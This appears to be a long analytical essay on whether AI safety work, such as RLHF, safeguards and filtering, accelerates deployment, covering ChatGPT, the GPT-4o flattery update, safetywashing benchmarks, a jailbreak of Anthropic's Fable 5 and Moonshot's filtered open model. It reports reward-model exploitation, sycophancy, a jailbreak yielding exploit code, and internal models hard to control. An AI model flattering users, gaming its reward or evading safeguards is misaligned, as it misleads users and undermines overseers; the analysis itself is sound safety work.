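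None of these three studies isolates how lower risk affects support for deployment. An experiment that did would still measure opinions about a hypothetical, and people might think differently after a disastrous heatwave or if they lived in a country where SAI threatened the rains.

The lack of deployment so far is also weak evidence. Gruener dates the first papers on reflecting sunlight to the 1960s. If the chance of somebody deploying SAI had been 1% in each of the past 60 years, there would still have been a 55% chance of reaching 2026 without it. For most of that time there was little research, less warming and no company selling particles, so the annual chance may be higher from now on.

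Better evidence would come from how organisations respond to results. It would be reassuring if Stardust dropped a particle after finding that sulfuric acid coats it, or if an independent regulator refused a field trial because of such a finding. It would be alarming if a government cited the new particles' safety to justify buying them while reviewers still disputed that safety. A few governments probably matter most. Erin Sikorsky, a former US intelligence official, told Hiar that the United States and China could each stop a deployment if they wanted to, and surveys of the British public cannot show what would persuade either country to allow one.

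## Human-feedback training and the commercial success of chatbots

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) went from a laboratory experiment to a mass-market product, ChatGPT, in five and a half years. The researchers who developed RLHF wanted AI systems to pursue the goals people actually have. After ChatGPT succeeded, companies across the industry rushed to build rivals. If safety research has ever sped up AI development, RLHF is the most likely example.

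### How the training works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in text from the internet. This teaches it a great deal, but not to do what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI give an example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. When they asked the company's GPT-3 in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more requests for stories. They used a four-step process to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, and called the result InstructGPT.

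OpenAI first had a team of about 40 contractors write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The roughly 13,000 prompts used at this stage came from the contractors and from OpenAI's customers.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons to learn from, and ranking nine gives 36.

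The researchers then fitted a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score, r. The difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average, over all the pairs, of

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer).

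If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If the rejected answer scores two points higher, the loss is 2.13, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. It maximises the average value of

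r − β log(p/p₀),

where p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability that the imitation-trained model would have given it, and β sets the price of drifting away from that earlier model. An answer that has become 20 times as likely costs 3.0β, or 0.3 points if β is 0.1. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those people have judged. Without it, the language model could drift towards strange answers that get high scores by mistake.

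Even a perfect reward model would inherit the contractors' disagreements. Any two of them chose the same answer only about 73% of the time.

### From backflips to customers' requests

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the method its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a study of video games and simulated robots. They started from the problem that people can't easily write a formula for many of the things they want. A robot that cleans a table, for example, needs some measure of a clean table, and if the measure is crude, the robot may score well without satisfying anybody. They connected this problem to wider concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values. They also wrote that solving it would greatly expand what reinforcement learning could do, so they intended the work to be useful from the start.

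In their experiments, a person watched pairs of one- or two-second clips and picked the better one. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do repeated backflips. On eight standard robot tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as giving the system the true scoring rule. Results on Atari games were more uneven. The human judgements for one game would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25, which made the method look practical for larger systems.

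Five years later, Ouyang and colleagues applied human-feedback training to the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers were sending. Contractors preferred answers from a version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 was given a carefully written introduction to help it follow instructions.

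The final training run for the largest InstructGPT used less than 2% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than building bigger models, and any company that wanted to sell language models could conclude the same.

### What the experiments found about safety

Preference ratings show that people liked the answers, not that the answers were safe. InstructGPT did improve on some measures of harm. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, a gain in both safety and usefulness.

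The results for toxic language were more mixed. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3 did. InstructGPT did not improve on GPT-3 in tests of social bias.

Human-feedback training made InstructGPT better at following users' instructions, including those of malicious users. During training, contractors prioritized helpfulness even when a request might be harmful. Ouyang and colleagues warn that models better at following users' intentions are also "easier to misuse", for example to write convincing misinformation.

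Suppose that a model's mistakes cause 80 units of harm and deliberate misuse causes 20. If training halves the harm from mistakes and doubles the harm from misuse, total harm falls from 100 to 80 at the same level of use. By the break-even formula, use can then grow by only 25% before total harm exceeds its original level. These numbers are invented, but ChatGPT's use grew so much that only a very large reduction in harm per user could have kept total harm from rising.

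Anthropic's researchers trained for harmlessness directly. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons. In one, people asked for help and picked the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to get the model to be abusive or to help with something like a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer so that training could steer away from it. The two aims conflicted so strongly that a reward model trained on one set did much worse than chance on the other.

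A language model trained only to be helpful was far easier to provoke into harmful answers than one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, which was still very helpful. But early versions of the second model were overcautious and told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Refusing is an easy way to score well on harmlessness, and the model had few examples of a good response to a dangerous request because people had marked only the worst answers.

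The comparison between these models is the best early evidence that human feedback can reduce harm, because the second set of judgements was collected for safety. The comparison covers only harms that a crowdworker can recognise in a conversation. Neither study tested whether the method would restrain a system that could deceive the people judging it.

Bai and colleagues also addressed the fear that safety training would make models less capable. The training did hurt small models, but large ones improved on nearly every standard test, and models already trained on computer code became better at programming. Bai and colleagues expected aligned models to be "more user-friendly and deployable" than raw ones. This is good news for safety researchers because, as Ouyang and colleagues point out, developers may not adopt a technique that makes their models perform worse. It also means that the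 safety techniques most likely to spread are those that help sell the product.

### The dispute over ChatGPT

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended this research two months after ChatGPT's release. Before 2017, most researchers Christiano talked to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had little interest in the deeper problems with doing so, such as how hard it is to judge the consequences of an AI system's actions. Getting the simple version to work made those problems easier to study. It also supplied parts for more ambitious proposals, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge which is right.

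As for the downsides, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He argued that imitation worked nearly as well, and that other developers would adopt RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. Avoiding it might even backfire, he thought, because the public would underestimate AI for longer and progress would be more abrupt once somebody made the models easy to use. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

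Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as roughly $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF, which he called the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

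Christiano first called the estimate unreasonable, but their views moved closer once they agreed on what they were counting. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023, including spending inside large companies, at $200 billion to $500 billion. An extra $10 billion would increase that by 2% to 5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano guessed that without ChatGPT's release, human-level AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly into advanced AI than most AI spending does. He also worried that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing laboratories and would make regulation harder.

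All of these figures are guesses, and they concern ChatGPT as a whole. To estimate the effect of RLHF, we also need to know its share of the credit and how much later a similar product would have appeared without it. If ChatGPT raised investment by $10 billion a year and RLHF deserves half the credit, then RLHF added $2.5 billion if the delay would have been six months, and $10 billion if it would have been two years.

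One commenter pointed out that this argument also weakens the case for the research's benefits. If other people would soon have developed RLHF, safety researchers gained little by doing it themselves. Christiano replied that doing things sooner, and in a different way, still matters. That is a fair answer, but it means a defender of the research can't count its benefits while dismissing its downsides as inevitable.

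### What was on sale before ChatGPT

Habryka's description of RLHF as the only substantial difference is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier products. Customers were already using instruction-following models while Ouyang and colleagues did their research, and those customers supplied most of the study's prompts. OpenAI cofounder John Schulman also recalls that the company had such models before ChatGPT (Patel, 2024, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*).

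People outside OpenAI could see how good its instruction-following models were. *Instruction Induction* (May 2022) gave models a few worked examples and asked them to state the instruction that the examples followed. OpenAI's largest instruction-following model reached at least 75% of human performance on 13 of 24 tasks, while the original GPT-3 was far behind on all 24.

None of these models caused nearly as much excitement as ChatGPT, which analysts at the bank UBS estimated had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The earlier models were mainly for software developers, who paid to use them, whereas anyone could talk to ChatGPT for free in a web browser. Christiano thought that this easier access, training for conversation, and improvements in the underlying model since GPT-3 mattered much more than RLHF. People were also reacting to several years of progress they hadn't noticed.

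But the earlier models are limited as evidence against RLHF's importance, because some of them had not gone through the whole process. Commenters cited OpenAI's list of models, which describes text-davinci-002 as trained to imitate answers that reviewers rated highly. Its successor, text-davinci-003, used reinforcement learning with a reward model and came out only days before ChatGPT. The lack of a boom earlier in 2022 therefore suggests that imitation without a free chat page wasn't enough to cause one, but it doesn't show what full RLHF would have done without such a page. One commenter who had tried conversing with text-davinci-002 found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out.

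### Could other methods have done the same work?

The InstructGPT study directly compared imitation with RLHF. About 73% of the time, contractors preferred a 175-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to one of the same size trained only on demonstrations.

The reward model's formula puts the gains on one scale. An 85% preference corresponds to a difference of 1.7 points, and a 73% preference to 1.0. By this measure, a little under 60% of InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 came from the stages after imitation. This is approximate, because real preferences needn't add up as the formula assumes. It still suggests that "nearly as well" overstates how well imitation worked, at least with the demonstrations OpenAI had then. Better demonstrations might have closed much of the gap.

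Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known to many users as Sydney, may have been an accidental test of whether a chatbot could succeed without RLHF. After its launch in February 2023, it became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka, relying on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, argued that imitation had failed to produce a viable product. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. We can't tell who is right without knowing how Microsoft trained it.

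Another commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does much more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide what to release largely by how well a model avoids bad answers. If so, RLHF sped up deployment partly by making companies more comfortable releasing their models. Trammell counts this effect as risk compensation, though here the companies would have been worried about their reputations rather than about the public.

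Google had also built a conversational model, LaMDA, without reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues describe how it learned from people's ratings of individual answers instead of comparisons. LaMDA supports Christiano's view that others would have produced a capable chatbot anyway. But Google had not turned it into a mass-market product when ChatGPT appeared, so a workable method didn't guarantee a release.

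Later methods have made parts of RLHF unnecessary. *InstructionCP* (2024) summarises several from 2023 and 2024. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model without a separate reward model, directly raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization needs only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human judgements of harmlessness with an AI system's, although it began with assistants that RLHF had already made helpful.

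These methods show that a developer can now do without the reward model, the reinforcement learning or some of the human judgements. They are weaker evidence about what would have happened in 2022, because they came after RLHF had shown how much preference data could achieve.

### How to separate the causes

A company could test the competing explanations by training one base model in two ways, with imitation alone and with full RLHF, and offering each version as a free chat page and as a tool for developers. It would randomly assign new users to the four groups and count how many were still using the product a month later. With 10,000 people in each group, it could measure the difference in retention between any two groups to within about 1.4 percentage points.

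The result would show how much the training and the interface each contribute to ordinary use. It wouldn't measure the effect of the publicity that brought people to ChatGPT, since users in different groups would read the same news. Releasing the versions at different times in different countries would measure some of that effect.

OpenAI's internal records would be better evidence than user numbers of whether RLHF made the company less cautious. If managers had refused to release an appealing imitation-trained chatbot because it was too offensive, and then approved the RLHF version, the safety improvement would have removed a real barrier. If they would have released either one, RLHF contributed only by making the product better. To estimate how much time RLHF saved, we would also need to know when laboratories with no connection to the original researchers began developing similar methods.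 Habryka asked for this evidence because the most obvious example, Anthropic, employed many of the same people.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Safety is hard to separate from usefulness in areas well beyond RLHF. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI systems that score well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. They gave 26 chat models 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then combined the results into one capability score, weighting the tests so that the score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, about 71%. They then compared each model's capability rank with its rank on a range of safety benchmarks.

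A correlation of 100% means that two rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises ethical considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
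| It avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| An AI judge rates its conversation highly | MT-Bench | 79% |
| People prefer its answers | Chatbot Arena | 62% |
| It treats demographic groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| It resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
| It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

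"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined largely tracked general capability. A developer could raise its scores on these just by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. The bigger model would probably also know more about biological weapons. A regulator or company board that relied on the wrong benchmark could therefore approve a model because its score had risen, even though the model had become more dangerous.

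The choice of measure can greatly affect how closely calibration appears to track accuracy. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Across language models, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. Another measure, which isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of only 20%.

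Ren and colleagues regard alignment with human preferences as especially prone to safetywashing, since people prefer smarter assistants. But their correlations don't show that safety work makes models more capable, because they are drawn from different models, and a company with more money can afford both a larger model and more safety training. The InstructGPT study is better evidence of causation because it compared versions of the same model before and after training. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, and the high correlations may change as companies adopt new training methods.

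They mainly recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. They also advise researchers to concentrate on problems that don't go away as models grow. This resembles Trammell's advice to favour safety work that does little to make the most capable systems more attractive. Such advice would have steered researchers away from much of RLHF, but perhaps not from the harmlessness training, since resistance to deliberate attack didn't improve with capability.

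### Flattery and the limits of approval

People still help to train chatbots, but their judgements are now one of several inputs to training. In May 2025 OpenAI explained how it updated ChatGPT, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The company starts with a model that has learned from raw text, trains it on ideal responses, including ones written by people, and then uses reinforcement learning with rewards from a variety of sources. Developers also reward models for results that a computer can check, such as code that passes its tests.

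On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and risky behaviour. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

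Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

For example, suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts half as much as the main signal, the honest answer wins by 1.10 to 1.05. If both count equally, the flattering answer wins by 1.5 to 1.2. The model then learns to give the flattering answer because it scores higher, without learning anything new about what is true or good for the user.

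Earlier experiments had shown milder versions of this problem. When Christiano and colleagues collected human judgements only at the beginning of training, a system playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their data and used one to train a language model. After about 150,000 training samples, the gap between that reward model's scores and the other's lower scores kept widening, a sign that the language model was exploiting errors in the reward model used to train it.

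In both studies, the remedy was to keep collecting fresh judgements as the system's behaviour changed. That would not have prevented the GPT-4o problem, because the thumbs-up data was already fresh and came from real users, but it measured how they felt about a reply at that moment. Someone encouraged to quit a job or confront a relative may be pleased with the answer and regret it a month later.

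*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that before the release, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the update on a sample of users, who liked it, and the company went ahead. Because user approval had also been part of the training, this test could hardly reveal what was wrong with the training.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in 10,000 of them had received a seriously harmful reply, that would have been 50,000 people. No public count exists of how many did.

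Sycophancy has sources other than human feedback. Ren and colleagues found that it also rose with capability among base models, which have had no chat training, and that the correlation was almost as strong as among chat models. Removing the thumbs-up reward could therefore reverse the April change without making a model candid.

OpenAI could reverse the update quickly because it runs ChatGPT on its own servers. Ouyang and colleagues noted in 2022 that this arrangement also lets a company monitor misuse and cut off abusive users, and that limiting harmful applications is much harder once anyone can download the model.

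## Safeguards as a condition for releasing AI models

Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether its managers would have released ChatGPT without RLHF. But for some later models, the developer explicitly named a safeguard as the reason it could release the model widely.

Companies set these conditions in safety frameworks, documents in which they promise specific protections once a model becomes dangerous in a particular way. The company describes an ability it considers dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If a model has the ability, or the tests can't rule it out, the company must not release the model until the matching protections are in place.

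Anthropic first applied a stricter level of protection under its framework in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. For the first time, the company couldn't rule out that a model could seriously help someone with basic technical training build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, though it hadn't established that the model could. It therefore added filters for requests about such weapons and tightened security against theft of the model.

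When a company's framework makes safeguards a condition for releasing a model, safety research is supposed to make deployment possible. Without adequate filters, Anthropic would have had to hold back Claude Opus 4 or depart from its own policy. The best argument for such frameworks is that they give a company that wants to sell its model a strong reason to pay for the filters. But they also give the company a reason to judge its filters good enough, and the company can change the framework because it wrote it.

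### One model, two releases

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defending software against attack, and released Claude Fable 5, which had many more, to the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

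Fable's most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that block a request or an answer that looks like it would help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got past them would usually be far from anything dangerous. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem. It knew that false alarms would frustrate users, but accepted them "in the interest of making the model's other capabilities widely available".

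The two releases show that safeguards let Anthropic offer the model more widely. It released the model to selected partners with few safeguards and to everyone with many. Most of the extra users wanted help with ordinary work, so the benefits of the wider release were probably large. But the safeguards had to be extremely effective to keep total misuse from rising. If the public release had a thousand times as many users, and they were no more likely than the partners to attempt an attack, the safeguards would have to prevent 99.9% of the harm to keep the total from rising. Members of the public are surely more likely to attempt an attack than vetted security teams, so the safeguards would have to prevent an even larger share.

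### Withdrawn on 12 June, restored on 1 July

Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

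The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting the vulnerability. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said this amounted to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later tested other models, including several weaker ones, and all of them could produce the same exploit.

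Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said the government's response "seems way out of line" with what the report contained, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic chose to show her the report, so she wasn't a neutral reviewer. But the test on weaker models is easy to repeat, and if the result holds up, attackers could get nearly everything they lost with Fable's withdrawal from other sources.

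In its account of the next two weeks, Anthropic mentions no change to the underlying model. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also caused more false alarms during routine programming. If each attempt were independent, a person who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting past a 99% block at least once, though Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to this technique, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

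The company also promised to give the government early access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. Meanwhile, the government may have been using the time to protect itself. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the national security agencies had hardened their defences, perhaps within weeks.

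The promises seem to have mattered more than the classifier. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the Commerce Department cited them in its 30 June letter as its basis for lifting the controls. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises. Government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that good, the new classifier can't explain much of the government's change of mind. It may still have helped officials justify the decision, since they could point to a specific flaw that Anthropic had fixed.

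Anthropic also had commercial reasons to settle. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that the company relied on federal contracts and was preparing to go public, which would have been difficult if the government might switch off its best product at any time.

### Approval without a published standard

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI had confirmed days earlier that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted.

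Critics with very different politics concluded that the United States now licensed AI models without admitting it. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and expected retaliation against companies that refused the supposedly voluntary tests. The left-leaning Center for American Progress made much the same complaint in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration reportedly finished a framework for such models in August but didn't publish it, and in October Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unknown which models the framework covered.

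A licence can be a useful barrier. In an essay published in June, days before Fable's withdrawal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. But the Commerce Department's letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls, as the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* points out. A company that wanted to build a reactor in 1962 could at least calculate how far from a town it had to be, whereas an AI developer in 2026 couldn't tell which safety improvement would win approval, so its safest course was to fix whatever officials had already noticed.

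### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the choice of baseline

A government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it can't do this with an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) anyone can download, run and modify. A developer that wants to limit the misuse of such a model has to take most of its precautions before release.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to do so with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as its predecessor, Kimi K3, with much more training. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company saw the model's hacking ability rise steadily during this extra training, and traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary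 programming tasks.

Moonshot used its own test to measure the effect. The test covers recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software, such as the Linux operating system. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the attacker chooses. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores of four models.

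| Model | Tasks solved | Kimi K3.1 Pro as released (81%) in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% | 9.5 points lower |
| V4.1-Flash, an open model from the rival company DeepSeek | 85.7% | 4.7 points lower |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous release | 33.3% | 47.7 points higher |

The released model is safer than the unfiltered version, since it fails at 19% of exploits instead of 9.5%. But it is far more dangerous than K3, because it solves more than twice as many exploits as K3 does. The filtering removed only about a sixth of the 57 points that the extra training would have added to K3's score.

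Both comparisons are accurate. Comparing the new model with its unfiltered version shows the safeguard's effect on the model, while comparing it with K3 shows how much more hacking ability people could now download from Moonshot. To find out whether the safeguard reduced harm, we need to know what Moonshot would have published without it. If the company would have published the unfiltered weights, filtering made the world slightly safer, but if it would have kept the new model on its own servers, filtering led to the release of a much better hacking tool than K3.

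If the harm from publishing a model is proportional to its score, the filtered model would do about 90% (81/90.5) as much harm as the unfiltered one. If filtering made Moonshot certain to publish, it lowered expected harm only if the chance of publishing the unfiltered model was above about 90%. That threshold would be lower if filtering mainly removed the ability to write the hardest exploits, which attackers can't get from weaker models. The overall score doesn't show which exploits the model can no longer write.

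Moonshot might well have published anyway, judging by its history. It had already released K3, which attempted exploits and network attacks despite its safeguards when American and British government researchers asked it to, according to NIST, the US standards agency. But K3 was much less capable than the best models. In a simulated takeover of a company network that requires 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

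For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot said its principle was not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026)). It said the released model was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software, especially old programs that rarely get a security review. DeepSeek's score supports Moonshot here, because it suggests attackers could already download a model at least as good at this kind of task.

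The principle is weak because it sets no limit on how dangerous a published model can be. Whenever a competitor releases a better hacking model, Moonshot's rule allows it to publish a more dangerous model than before. If several developers follow the same rule, each can truthfully say that it isn't extending the frontier, while the hacking ability available to any attacker rises as quickly as the best closed models improve.

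Moonshot AI promised the weights by 4 November, and anyone can now download them from its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested the model on three new simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi was the first open-weight model to do about as well as Mythos 5, though neither could complete the institute's hardest network. About five months after Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners, anyone with enough computing power could run a similar model.

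This result also limits what Fable's classifiers could achieve. Safeguards on a closed model delay attackers until an open model catches up, and in July AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months. That delay is still valuable if defenders use it to find and repair flaws, but less so if the closed company's success pushes its competitors to publish sooner.

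Filtering should be harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because the user has to teach the model a missing skill rather than just get it to use one it already has. But outsiders can train an open model further, and Moonshot's comparison doesn't measure how much training they would need to restore the missing 9.5 points. Maier suggests that other developers publish the same comparison between filtered and unfiltered versions. They could also announce in advance what they will do if the filtering fails, which would provide some evidence about whether the safeguard is a real condition for release.

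### Visible problems and hidden ones

Officials and executives readily understand the danger of hacking, and both Anthropic and Moonshot worked on it before releasing their models. This fits Wei Dai's argument that solving the problems leaders can see leads to earlier deployment, while obscure problems remain unsolved. In the comments on *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai's examples of visible problems include a model helping terrorists build biological weapons and a model saying it wants to exterminate humanity. Dai thought the problem most visible to xAI was probably "wokeness". Leaders' attention is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a problem could do.

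Dai argues that once a researcher has made leaders notice an obscure problem, solving it could do more harm than good if other obscure problems remain. Dai thinks researchers should be ready to change direction when this happens, even though career and institutional pressures favor continuing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns the public about AI escaping human control, and Dai similarly worries that if somebody appeared to solve that problem, the public would see no reason left to wait.

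One reader said the post had made them care slightly less about protecting against AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. That response would be a mistake if companies will release the models anyway. Another reader worried less about false confidence than about work on visible problems making hidden ones worse, with RLHF as the central example. The flattery that OpenAI had to remove from ChatGPT is a mild case of this.

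The most common objection was that leaders don't wait for solutions. One commenter expected competition to push companies to deploy a system even if researchers had shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. Another compared AI models to websites, which owners release early and fix after users find faults. Dai replied that the argument still works if we replace "legible" problems with problems that are likely to hold up deployment. But this change makes the claim much narrower, because we then have to examine each problem separately.

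A safety problem can be visible to a company's leaders without delaying a release. One commenter gave the example of the descriptions companies write of how their models should behave. Anthropic probably wouldn't postpone a release because its description was mediocre, so improving the description would make the model safer without making it arrive sooner. The same commenter argued that researchers make the fastest progress on a danger once they can demonstrate it in experiments, which is also when leaders can see it. Avoiding work on visible problems would therefore mean giving up some of the most productive research.

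Research on a visible problem can also slow deployment when it fails to solve the problem. One reader pointed out that if attacks on safeguards keep succeeding and defences keep breaking, policymakers have more reason to be cautious. Fable's withdrawal is an unusually clear example, because Amazon's researchers stopped a major release by showing that its safeguards had a flaw. It also illustrates Dai's concern, because the release resumed 19 days later, after Anthropic had fixed the flaw and made its promises. Officials had acted on a flaw they could see, even though weaker models could apparently do the same damage. The settlement did not require Anthropic to solve any deeper problem of controlling its models.

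Some commenters doubted that unsolved philosophical problems are a reason to delay. One suggested that most of these problems could wait if people can still correct an advanced AI after they build it. Dai's concern about who would make the corrections, and with what values, is a reasonable reply, but it also shows why such problems rarely stop a release. A company that can test whether a filter blocks instructions for a cyberattack has no comparable test for whether humanity is wise enough to direct a very powerful machine.

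### Models that staff think are too dangerous to release

When commenters pointed to the companies' haste in 2025, one reader replied, as Trammell had, that the models at the time weren't very dangerous.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that by late 2026 many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

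These reports are the best evidence so far that AI developers hold back because of danger, so they strengthen Dai's argument. If a company is withholding a valuable model because it can't control it, a method of control would let the company release it. But employees' opinions aren't company decisions, and statements hedged with "could" or "might" are easy to abandon. The companies had also already built the models, so any restraint applied only to releasing them.

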